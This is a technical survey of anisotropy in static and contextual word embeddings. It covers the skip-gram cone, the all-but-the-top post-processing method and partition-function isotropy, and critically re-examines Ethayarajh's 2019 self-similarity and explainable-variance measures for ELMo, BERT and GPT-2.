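# Anisotropy in contextual embedding spaces: the narrow cone, rogue dimensions and their effect on similarity and probing

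## Word vectors, cosine similarity and the shared mean, up to 2018

Language models turn each word of a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers compare these vectors to find out what a model has learned about the words, usually by measuring the angle between two of them. A set of vectors is anisotropic when it is spread unevenly across directions, either because the vectors crowd towards one side of the space or because most of their variation runs along a few lines. Both make angles hard to interpret, since the vectors of two unrelated words may still point in similar directions. The major disputes about anisotropy concern models released from 2018 onwards, but most of the ideas in them come from earlier work on a simpler kind of vector.

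### Static vectors, contextual embeddings and layers

A static word vector stays the same in every sentence where the word appears. The programs word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) process a large body of text and produce a table with one vector per word, so *bank* has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution. Researchers still build and study such tables. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained theirs on text tagged for part of speech. This gives a word separate vectors as a noun and as a verb, but each vector is still the same in every sentence.

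A contextual embedding is the vector that a model computes for a word in one particular sentence. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 do this in stages called layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below, mixes in information from the surrounding words and puts out a new vector for every position. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, numbers the input as layer 0 and studies a BERT with twelve layers above it, so the word *dog* in two different sentences has two different vectors in each of the twelve. (Strictly, these models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

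Inside such models a step called LayerNorm keeps the vectors to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced it in *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a vector with coordinates $a_1, \dots, a_H$, it computes the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of those coordinates and puts out

$$g_i \, \frac{a_i - m}{s} + b_i .$$

The model learns one $g_i$ and one $b_i$ for each dimension (coordinate) of the vector and uses the same values for every token. The $b_i$ therefore add the same fixed vector to every output of the step, and a large $g_i$ can make one dimension much larger than the rest. The $m$ in the formula is the average of the coordinates of a single vector, not the mean vector of a collection of tokens, so subtracting it does not remove an offset that all the tokens share.

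### Why an offset inflates cosine

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, but it can change when the same vector is subtracted from both. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an inner product of 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1, although the distance between the points is unchanged. The original cosine was high only because it measures the angle at the origin, and both points lie far from the origin in nearly the same direction.

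Across a whole vocabulary, the average inner product over all pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself, equals the squared length of the mean vector. If all the vectors had the same length, the average cosine would be the squared ratio of the mean vector's length to theirs. A mean vector half as long as the typical vector gives an average cosine of about 0.25, and one nine tenths as long gives about 0.81. Real vectors differ in length, so these figures are estimates, but useful ones. For comparison, two random directions in 300 dimensions have a cosine between -0.12 and 0.12 about 95% of the time. The mean cosine of randomly drawn pairs, called the *average random cosine*, became the standard measure of anisotropy in 2019.

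The mean of a set of vectors gives its location, and the covariance matrix describes its shape. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the variances of the dimensions, and the other entries measure how much each pair of dimensions varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from largest variance to smallest. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, computed these components for the text of *War and Peace* using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. The first component accounted for 7.00 per cent of the variance and the second for 4.21 per cent, whereas an even spread would have given each component about 0.33 per cent.

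### Two senses of isotropy

The word *isotropic* has two meanings in this literature, and much later confusion comes from mixing them up. In the loose sense, a set of vectors is isotropic when the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors is near zero, which depends mostly on the mean. In the strict sense, it is isotropic when the variance is equal in every direction, so that the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, hold that only the strict sense counts as isotropy. The mean is irrelevant in this sense, because shifting all the vectors by the same amount doesn't change their covariance.

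Strict isotropy and a near-zero average cosine between random vectors can each occur without the other. A round ball of points centred far from the origin is isotropic in the strict sense, but its average random cosine is close to 1. If the ball is centred on the origin and stretched in one direction, it is no longer strictly isotropic, but its average random cosine is zero. Rudman and colleagues draw clouds centred on zero with a variance of 1 in one direction and 1, 3 or 75 in the other, and the average random cosine is zero for all of them. Ethayarajh describes the loose sense as vectors being uniform in direction, which is a stronger condition than a zero average, because points spread evenly on both sides of the origin along a single line also average to zero.

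### Negative sampling and the skip-gram cone

Static vectors fail in both senses. The failure in the loose sense is easiest to understand in skip-gram with negative sampling, the best-known word2vec algorithm, because its training objective suggests a reason.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained vectors to predict the words that surround a given word. Each word has two of them, a word vector for its role in the centre and a context vector for its role as a neighbour. Users normally keep the word vectors and discard the others. Predicting a neighbour outright would mean scoring the entire vocabulary, between a hundred thousand and ten million words, at each step. Negative sampling substitutes a cheaper task. The algorithm takes a pair that did occur in the text, makes $k$ false pairs by drawing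 random words as neighbours, and learns to tell the real pair from the false ones. For a word vector $w$, a real context vector $c$ and false ones $c_1, \dots, c_k$, it maximizes

$$\log \sigma(w \cdot c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-w \cdot c_i),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 false pairs for small training sets and 2 to 5 for large ones. Some false pairs are indispensable. As *word2vec Explained* (2014) points out, training needs something to stop all the vectors from taking the same value, because with only real pairs to score, one large shared vector would do very well.

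In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional skip-gram vectors on a Wikipedia sample with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words. They picked 400 words evenly from four frequency bands and computed the inner product of each word's vector with the mean word vector. All of these products were large and positive. The context vectors had negative inner products with the same mean, so the two sets occupy opposite cones, and almost every inner product of a word vector with a context vector was negative. In GloVe, which they trained for comparison, the context vectors were close to noisy copies of the word vectors, and whether a word vector pointed towards the mean or away from it depended on the word's frequency.

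Mimno and Thompson explain this by the training steps. Each step pulls the word vector towards the real context vector with weight $1 - \sigma(w \cdot c)$ and pushes it away from each false one with weight $\sigma(w \cdot c_i)$. Early in training, all the products are near zero and all the weights are near one half, so the $k$ pushes outweigh the single pull and the two sets of vectors separate. The products then become negative, the pushes weaken, and the two forces roughly balance. With five false pairs, the average pull on the word *tuesday* settled at 0.693 and the average push at 0.138, for a total push of 0.69. For *the*, the match is looser, at 0.581 against 0.91. When Mimno and Thompson raised the number of false pairs from 1 to 15, the inner product with the mean rose, and ten random starts at each setting gave indistinguishable results. The size of the context window made no difference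 to the pattern, and adding dimensions increased the effect only a little.

An earlier theorem points the same way. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, had worked out what the objective asks for at its optimum:

$$w \cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w, c) - \log k .$$

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Five false pairs thus lower every inner product by 1.6, and fifteen lower it by 2.7. The simplest way to lower all the products at once is to reserve one direction, with every word vector on its positive side and every context vector on its negative side. This is the arrangement Mimno and Thompson found. The match is only suggestive, because Levy and Goldberg assume enough dimensions for each product to take its value independently of the others, and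 fifty dimensions are far too few.

The cone did little harm to scores on two standard tests, SimLex and MEN, which compare a model's ranking of word pairs by similarity with a ranking by people. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean from their vectors, the correlation went from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex and from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN. Small changes are expected because the tests use rank correlation, and an offset that raises all cosines by about the same amount leaves their order mostly unchanged.

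### A common mean and a few dominating directions

In the same year, *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined a wider range of static vectors, including the published word2vec and GloVe sets that most people used. Every set had a mean well away from zero. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper. The ratio is calculated from them, and its square estimates the average cosine between random pairs of vectors, assuming all vectors have equal length.

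| Vectors | Average length | Length of mean | Ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| GloVe (Common Crawl) | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| RAND-WALK (Wikipedia) | 2.27 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| CBOW (Wikipedia) | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Skip-gram (Wikipedia) | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Mu and Viswanath put the ratio of the mean vector's length to the average vector length at between one sixth and one half. Skip-gram has the highest ratio, 0.54, as Mimno and Thompson's results would lead one to expect. At that ratio, two random words have an average cosine of roughly 0.3, a strong departure from chance in 300 dimensions. But the cone is rather wide, since a typical vector lies about 57 degrees from the mean.

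The second finding is that, with the mean removed, the variance along successive principal components falls almost exponentially over about the first ten of 300 and then levels off, so a few directions dominate. These directions largely reflect word frequency, and common and rare words separate visibly when plotted on the first two components. In Degli Esposti and Montemurro's analysis of *War and Peace*, one end of the first component has *gerasim*, *maidservant* and *irritably*, which occur a few times in the novel, and the other has *any*, *government*, *than* and *people*. They found much the same first component in *Ulysses*, *Great Expectations* and *On the Origin of Species*, and attributed it to GloVe rather than to the books.

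*Frequency-aware Dimension Selection for Static Word Embedding by Mixed Product Distance* (2023) gives the usual argument for removing frequency information from word vectors, that how common a word is has no bearing on what it means. This seems right for comparing two words. The argument is less clear for comparing sentences, where frequency is useful as a weight because words such as *the* and *of* should count for little. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes a training method that ends up shortening the vectors of common words. During training, the rank correlation between a vector's length and its word's frequency rank rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

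### The all-but-the-top algorithm

Mu and Viswanath's method removes what the word vectors have in common. It works on trained vectors $v(w)$ and needs no retraining.

1. Compute the mean of all the vectors in the vocabulary and subtract it from each, giving $\tilde v(w)$.
2. Compute the principal components $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of the centred vectors.
3. Remove from each centred vector its part along the first $D$ components:

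$$v'(w) = \tilde v(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i \cdot \tilde v(w)\big)\, u_i .$$

(The formula printed in the paper has $v(w)$ inside the bracket, which would leave a small constant behind. The accompanying text describes the projection given here.) The only parameter to choose is $D$, and the rule of thumb is $d/100$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This gives three for the usual 300 dimensions. Mu and Viswanath used three for word2vec and two for GloVe, and found that the rule held up to 1,000 dimensions. They call the procedure counter-intuitive, which is fair because denoising normally removes the weakest components and keeps the strongest. Researchers later applied the same procedure to contextual embeddings.

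### The partition function as a measure of isotropy

Mu and Viswanath also wanted to show that the treated vectors were more isotropic, and they took their measure from a theory that assumed isotropy from the outset. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, model a text as the product of a slowly wandering vector $c$, which stands for whatever is under discussion. A word appears with probability proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v(w))$. To make these into probabilities one divides by their sum over the vocabulary, the partition function

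$$Z(c) = \sum_{w} \exp\big(c \cdot v(w)\big).$$

If the word vectors have no preferred direction, $Z(c)$ is nearly the same for every $c$. The theory's main theorem, which links inner products to PMI, depends on $Z(c)$ being nearly constant. Arora and colleagues tested whether it was, using 1,000 random directions. Most values of $Z(c)$ lay within 10 per cent of the average, and the values for GloVe vectors were also tightly concentrated.

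Mu and Viswanath made this into a score, the smallest value of $Z(c)$ over all unit vectors $c$ divided by the largest. It runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect isotropy. (It also changes when one merely shifts or rescales the cloud, to which Rudman and colleagues later objected.) Expanding the exponential shows what the score responds to. Let $n$ be the number of words and $\bar v$ their mean vector. Keeping only the first-order term gives

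$$I \approx \frac{n - n\|\bar v\|}{n + n\|\bar v\|} = \frac{1 - \|\bar v\|}{1 + \|\bar v\|},$$

which equals 1 only when the mean is zero. The second-order term brings in the smallest and largest singular values of the table of vectors, $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, whose squares measure how much the vectors extend in their least and most favoured directions:

$$I \approx \frac{n - n\|\bar v\| + \tfrac12 \sigma_{\min}^2}{n + n\|\bar v\| + \tfrac12 \sigma_{\max}^2} .$$

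This equals 1 only if the mean is zero and the singular values are all equal. The first condition rules out an offset and corresponds to the subtraction step in the algorithm. The second is isotropy in the strict sense and corresponds to the projection step.

These approximations are very coarse, as Mu and Viswanath say. GloVe's mean has length 3.15, for which the first formula gives −0.52, but a ratio of two positive sums cannot be negative. The approximations also match the algorithm only loosely. Deleting the top $D$ components lowers $\sigma_{\max}$ but leaves no variance in those $D$ directions, and vectors with no variance in three out of 300 directions are not strictly isotropic.

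They computed $Z(c)$ at the eigenvectors of the table and calculated the score from the smallest and largest values. The score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. Since a search over a few hundred directions can miss the true minimum and maximum, these figures may be too high but not too low. Even so, the starting value for GloVe is much lower than the near-constant $Z(c)$ reported by Arora and colleagues would suggest. Arora and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors and scaled $c$ differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the choice of directions probably accounts for much of the gap. A random direction in 300 dimensions usually has only a small component along any given line, so a thousand random draws will mostly miss the few directions where $Z(c)$ is most extreme, while the eigenvectors pick them out directly.

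Mu and Viswanath prove that the theorem still holds if each word vector consists of a common mean, a bounded part along a few directions and an isotropic remainder. The bound requires a certain quantity to be small relative to the number of dimensions. They measured it at about 40 for 300-dimensional vectors.

### What removing the common parts gained

The main test was again the ranking of word pairs by similarity. The scores are rank correlations with human judgements, multiplied by 100.

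| Test set | word2vec before | Change after treatment | GloVe before | Change after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 76.08 | +2.26 | 76.96 | −2.60 |
| WordSim-353 | 68.29 | +0.76 | 73.79 | +3.00 |
| Rare words | 53.74 | +0.59 | 46.41 | +5.63 |
| MEN | 78.20 | +0.88 | 80.49 | +1.29 |
| MTurk | 68.23 | +1.12 | 69.29 | +1.56 |
| SimLex-999 | 44.20 | +0.90 | 40.83 | +4.14 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 36.35 | +0.15 | 28.33 | +3.90 |

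Mu and Viswanath report an average improvement of 2.3 per cent alongside these results but 1.7 per cent in their introduction. The second figure matches the table, whose fourteen changes average 1.7 points. They describe the gain as consistent across all seven test sets, but GloVe lost 2.6 points on RG65. That set has only 65 word pairs, so neither this loss nor word2vec's gain of 2.3 points on it means much. The larger sets provide stronger evidence. GloVe gained about four points on both SimLex and SimVerb and more than five on rare words, where one would expect a frequency effect to do the most damage. Word2vec gained less than a point on each of these three sets.

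Results on other tests were mixed. In sorting concepts into categories, word2vec improved on all three test sets. It gained nine points on one of them, but that set has only 44 concepts, so the gain amounts to four concepts. GloVe did not change on two of the three. Accuracy on analogies such as "Chicago is to Illinois as Houston is to what?" barely changed, rising from 72.93 to 73.44 per cent for word2vec. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because the method for solving analogies already subtracts one word vector from another, which cancels much of what the words share.

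The effect was largest for sentences. When each sentence was represented by the average of its word vectors and sentences were compared by cosine, GloVe's score rose from 49.19 to 56.76 and word2vec's from 60.88 to 61.45. Averaging makes a shared mean more of a problem, because the parts specific to each word partly cancel while the common part remains. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) reports an extreme case in which job descriptions were represented as averages of all their words, and the common mean was 11/12 as long as the typical vector. Squaring that ratio gives a cosine of about 0.84 for two descriptions picked at random.

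These scores combine the effects of both steps of the algorithm, so they do not show whether the mean or the dominating directions caused the harm. For single words, the evidence leans towards the directions. Mimno and Thompson subtracted only the mean and gained almost nothing, although they used small vectors from a small corpus. The frequency effect also differs from word to word, so it can reorder a ranking in a way that a constant offset cannot.

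Mu and Viswanath also fed the vectors to neural networks that classify texts, and the treated vectors did better in 34 of 40 comparisons. They tried values of $D$ from 0 to 4 and reported the best result, which favours the treatment. In a smaller but more informative experiment in their appendix, they added a first layer that could subtract a vector $b$ from every input. They trained $b$ with the rest of the network, once on the original word vectors and once on the treated ones. If the network learns to remove the mean, the $b$ from the first run should equal the $b$ from the second plus the mean. The average cosine between the first $b$ and this sum was 0.66, which is very high for 300 dimensions. A similar test for the projection step was inconclusive. A trained classifier with a bias term can therefore cancel much of a shared mean by itself, whereas cosine similarity has no parameters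 that could do this.

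## The 2019 finding: contextual embeddings in a narrow cone

For the static vectors that Mu and Viswanath measured, the average cosine between random pairs is roughly 0.06 to 0.29. In 2019 Ethayarajh measured contextual embeddings and got about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer, where even the vectors of unrelated words point in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh also introduced three measures of how far a word's vector depends on its context, each with a correction for anisotropy. Later researchers have replicated the high cosines many times, but the correction is weaker than it looks. One of the main results, that a static vector explains less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings, also does not fit the formula printed for it.

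### Three models and three measures

Ethayarajh compared three models that use context differently. ELMo (2018) has two recurrent layers that process the sentence in both directions. Its input layer builds each word's vector from the word's characters alone, so that vector is the same in every sentence. BERT, tested in its 12-layer base cased version, uses the words on both sides of each position. GPT-2, also with 12 layers, uses only the words that come before.

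The sentences came from the SemEval similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which programs rate how close two sentences are in meaning. They are useful because the same words appear in different contexts. *Dog*, for example, appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts and estimated the averages from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations.

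Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors that one layer computes for a word $w$ in $n$ contexts. The *self-similarity* of the word is the average cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(x_j, x_k) .$$

It equals 1 if the layer ignores context. *Intra-sentence similarity* compares the words of one sentence $s$. If their vectors are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and the mean of these is $\bar y$, then

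$$\mathrm{IntraSim}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \cos(\bar y, y_i) .$$

For the *maximum explainable variance*, one puts the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$:

$$\mathrm{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} .$$

Ethayarajh describes maximum explainable variance as the share of variance in a word's contextual embeddings that their first principal component explains, and as an upper limit on how well a static vector could replace those embeddings.

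Each measure has a baseline, computed separately for every layer. For self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity, it is the average random cosine. For maximum explainable variance, it is the share that the first principal component explains in a random sample of words. The adjusted measure is the raw figure minus the baseline. Suppose *dog* has a self-similarity of 0.95. If random words in that layer have an average cosine of 0, the adjusted figure is 0.95, and context hardly changes the vector. If random words average 0.99, the adjusted figure is −0.04, and context changes the vector a great deal, because two uses of *dog* are on average less alike than two random words.

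### The cone, layer by layer

The average cosine between randomly sampled words was clearly above zero in every layer of the three models except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2, it stayed near 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. If all vectors had the same length, an average cosine of 0.6 would put a typical vector about 39 degrees from the mean, and 0.99 would put it within six degrees. Ethayarajh therefore describes the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in all three models, though BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher average than its last. Because nearly all the layers that use context were more anisotropic than the input layers, Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent in contextualization or at least a by-product of it. Researchers have since proposed other possible causes.

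In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) repeated the comparison on about 12 million token vectors from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. They used two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained BERT). They split the average squared length of the vectors, $Q$, into the squared length of the mean vector, $M$, and the total variance, $V$, so that $Q = M + V$. For vectors of equal length, $M/Q$ is the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors. This ratio generally rose with depth in all six models.

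Some models are much more anisotropic than others. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports far higher average cosines for GPT-2 and XLNet, which it classes as unidirectional, than for BERT and ELECTRA. This suggests that a model that sees context on only one side would become less anisotropic if it could see both. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) expected this and tested it in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. They used Sheared-Llama, a Llama model pruned to 1.3 billion parameters, which, like GPT-2, uses only the preceding words. They compared the original with a version that an earlier project had converted to attend in both directions by training it further to fill in masked tokens. Two more versions had also gone through contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. For each layer, the researchers sampled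 target words 1,000 times and averaged the cosines.

Contrary to their hypothesis, the bidirectional version had a higher average random cosine than the original in every layer. Their conclusion refers to an increase in isotropy, which contradicts the measurements and is presumably a slip. Supervised contrastive training, which normally uses labelled pairs, gave the highest averages. Unsupervised contrastive training lowered them the most, and its averages declined overall in the later layers. In all the Llama versions, the averages peaked suddenly in the second layer, which did not happen in Ethayarajh's models, and then levelled off in the middle layers. They rose again towards the end in every version except the unsupervised one. BERT's averages climbed throughout and spiked in the last few layers.

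The conversion changed the attention and added training at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change raised the cosines. But it is evidence against the idea that one-sided attention makes GPT-2 and Llama anisotropic. The two kinds of contrastive training had opposite effects, which also suggests that the training objective matters at least as much as the direction of attention.

### Does context matter more in higher layers?

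Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three of Ethayarajh's models. GPT-2 had the lowest values, and Ethayarajh calls its last-layer vectors almost maximally context-specific. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports the same decline for BERT and RoBERTa, using the same adjustment.

The adjustment itself produces part of this decline. Self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so if the baseline is $B$, the adjusted figure cannot exceed $1 - B$. With a baseline of 0.99, every word would score 0.01 or less, even if the layer gave it the same vector in every context. GPT-2's last layer was therefore bound to look highly context-specific.

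Subtracting the baseline also fails to undo the effect of an offset. Imagine a layer with an average random cosine of 0 and an average self-similarity of 0.5. Now add one fixed vector to all the others, at right angles to them and with 99 times their squared length. Random pairs then have a cosine of 99/100, or 0.99, and pairs of the same word have 99.5/100, or 0.995. The adjusted self-similarity drops from 0.5 to 0.005, although the added vector has nothing to do with context. Dividing by the largest possible value,

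$$\frac{\mathrm{SelfSim} - B}{1 - B},$$

gives 0.5 both before and after.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira computed nearly the same ratio. They split the total variance into the spread of each token's vectors around that token's mean and the spread of these means around the overall mean. For vectors of equal length, the second part's share of the total variance equals the ratio above, with self-similarity averaged over tokens in proportion to their frequency. This share fell with depth in all six models, including both versions of GPT-2, so the uses of a word do spread out relative to the differences between words.

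Two studies also found that raw self-similarity, with no baseline subtracted, falls across BERT's layers. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, report a downward trend that is not strictly monotonic. Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics*, report a decline in the average for BERT-base. A growing offset would have raised raw self-similarity, so it cannot explain these declines. The direction of Ethayarajh's result therefore seems right for BERT and GPT-2, but the size of the effect is much less certain. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that self-similarity is consistently high in every layer once five dimensions are removed.

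### Which words vary most

Words such as *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest self-similarities in every layer. In ELMo, *and*, *of*, *'s*, *the* and *to* had the five lowest averages. Ethayarajh found this surprising because these words have few senses, and concluded that the variety of a word's contexts, rather than the number of its meanings, drives the variation in its vectors.

The number of meanings a word has does affect its self-similarity when other things are equal. Garí Soler and Apidianaki took 418 English words with one sense and 418 with several, and collected ten sentences for each from a corpus annotated for word sense. They balanced the data for frequency and part of speech, since common words tend to have more senses. Words with one sense had higher self-similarity in every layer of BERT. For words with several senses, self-similarity was lowest when the ten sentences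 covered as many senses as possible. Even when all ten used the word in the same sense, self-similarity was lower than for single-sense words, which suggests that BERT's vectors contain some information about a word's other meanings.

Occurring in varied contexts is not enough to give a word low self-similarity either. Sevastjanova and colleagues examined 496 words in 800 sentences of news text. Prepositions had low self-similarity from the middle layers of BERT onwards, as Ethayarajh's account predicts. But quantifiers such as *some* and *every*, which also occur in all kinds of sentences, stayed in the middle of the range across all layers, and modal verbs such as *must* and *should* ended up there too.

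Word frequency probably contributes as well. In the sixth layer of BERT, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the vectors of common tokens are more spread out than those of rare ones and have a mean closer to the origin. Stopwords are the most common words. Subtracting the baseline cannot correct for this, because it lowers every word's score in a layer by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

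### Words in the same sentence

Ethayarajh compared words within the same sentence and found a different pattern in each model. In ELMo, the words became more similar to one another in higher layers. In BERT, they generally became less similar but stayed more similar than random words. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than random words in most layers. The adjusted similarity score was above 0.20 in all but one layer of ELMo and BERT and close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2.

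These scores are hard to interpret because the measure and its baseline are different kinds of quantity. Intra-sentence similarity compares each word with the mean of the sentence, and that mean includes the word itself. The baseline compares two separate words. If $n$ vectors of equal length have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, the cosine of each with their mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho} ,$$

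which is larger than $\rho$ whenever $\rho$ is below 1. Ten unrelated words thrown together would score 0.32 if the baseline were 0, and 0.68 if it were 0.4. The adjusted scores would be 0.32 and 0.28. A score above 0.20 is therefore weak evidence that BERT places words from the same sentence closer together than random words. A better baseline would come from artificial sentences made of randomly chosen words.

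The excess also shrinks as the baseline rises, to 0.20 at a baseline of 0.6 and almost nothing at 0.99. This may explain part of BERT's downward drift. ELMo's scores rose despite this bias, since its baseline was also rising, so its result is the most secure of the three. GPT-2's result is harder to explain. At a baseline of 0.6, a ten-word sentence with an adjusted score of 0 would need an average cosine of only 0.29 between its words, far below the baseline for random words. More likely, the vectors differ greatly in length, in which case one very long vector would dominate the sentence mean and pull it away from the other words.

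Feng and colleagues also measured similarity within sentences. It increased with depth in the bidirectional Llama and in the version with supervised contrastive training, much as the cosine of random words did. BERT generally had the lowest values in the late layers. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of the increase in Llama comes from words sharing a sentence.

### The 5 per cent claim

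Ethayarajh reports that, after adjustment, a static vector explains less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings on average, in every layer of all three models, and concludes that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case. Before adjustment, the figure is also below 5 per cent in all layers of ELMo and BERT, but around 30 per cent in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

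The printed formula cannot give such low values for BERT. It uses the singular values of the matrix as it stands, without first subtracting the mean vector. As Data 100's *PCA II*, a set of university course notes, explains, squared singular values add up to the total variance only if the data are centred. Otherwise they add up to the total squared length, and the largest one includes most of the contribution of the mean. Taking the direction of the mean vector $\bar x$ as a candidate for the top component gives a lower bound:

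$$\mathrm{MEV}(w) \geq \frac{\|\bar x\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2} .$$

If the vectors have equal length, the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. This average is at least as large as self-similarity, so raw maximum explainable variance should never fall below raw self-similarity when the lengths are equal.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give the numbers needed to check this for two words in the sixth layer of BERT-base (uncased, whereas Ethayarajh used the cased version). For *once*, the squared length of the mean is 239.9 and the average squared length is 494.1, which gives a bound of 49 per cent. For *winked*, the figures are 404.5 and 485.6, which give a bound of 83 per cent. Both bounds are at least ten times the reported average for BERT.

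Ethayarajh's own results raise the same problem. Two random words in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. Two uses of the same word should have a higher average, so the raw figure should exceed 60 per cent unless the vectors vary widely in length. ELMo's input layer gives each word the same vector in every context, so the formula gives exactly 100 per cent. Ethayarajh's later summary for the Stanford AI Lab confirms that the figure should be 100 per cent when a word's vectors do not depend on context.

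The most likely explanation is that the calculation subtracted the mean first, as standard software for principal components does. Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, defined the measure on the centred matrix and computed it for words from recorded British conversations, using BERT-large. Their values were 0.06 for *duty*, 0.09 for *planet* and 0.06 for *marriage*, close to those in the 2019 paper.

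They too concluded that a static vector would be a poor substitute, but the centred measure does not support this. The static vector that replaces a set of vectors with the smallest squared error is their mean, which centring removes first. The measure then shows only how much of the variation around the mean lies along a single line. Suppose a word's vectors in 768 dimensions differ only by a tiny amount of random noise, equal in all directions. A static vector would replace them almost perfectly, yet the first component would explain only about 0.13 per cent of the variance. If the vectors instead formed two tight groups far apart, one for each of two meanings, the first component would explain nearly all the variance, but a single static vector would be a bad replacement.

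Even centring does not fully account for the raw average. After centring, a word with $n$ contexts has at most $n - 1$ components, so the largest must explain at least $1/(n-1)$ of the variance. For a word with five contexts, the minimum Ethayarajh allowed, this is 25 per cent. Only words with more than 20 contexts can have values below 5 per cent. In ordinary text, most words that occur at least five times do not occur that often, so an average below 5 per cent implies that frequent words dominated the sample. Subtracting a baseline does not correct for this minimum, because the baseline comes from 1,000 vectors and has no comparable minimum.

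A related conclusion of the paper holds up better. Ethayarajh argued that the models do not simply choose from a short list of vectors, one for each sense of a word, because the first component would then explain much more of the variance. If a word had only $k$ distinct vectors, the first component after centring would have to explain at least $1/(k-1)$ of the variance. Haket and Daniels's value of 0.06 for *duty* would require at least 17 distinct vectors, even allowing for rounding. This rules out a short list of exact vectors, but not clusters with some scatter. Haket and Daniels did find five clusters for *duty*, including being on duty, duty as a tax and duty as an obligation.

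### Static vectors made from contextual ones

Ethayarajh also made a static vector for each word from the first principal component of its contextual embeddings, and compared these vectors with GloVe and FastText, another set of static vectors. The first four tests below cover word similarity, the next three cover analogies and relations between words, and the last two cover sorting words into categories.

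| Test | GloVe | FastText | BERT layer 1 | BERT layer 12 | GPT-2 layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.194 | 0.239 | 0.315 | 0.233 | 0.174 |
| MEN | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.339 | 0.432 | 0.394 | 0.325 | 0.176 |
| Rare words | 0.127 | 0.176 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.183 |
| Google analogies | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.236 | 0.184 | 0.052 |
| MSR analogies | 0.312 | 0.289 | 0.389 | 0.307 | 0.081 |
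| SemEval-2012 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.033 |
| BLESS | 0.390 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.360 | 0.220 |
| AP | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.184 |

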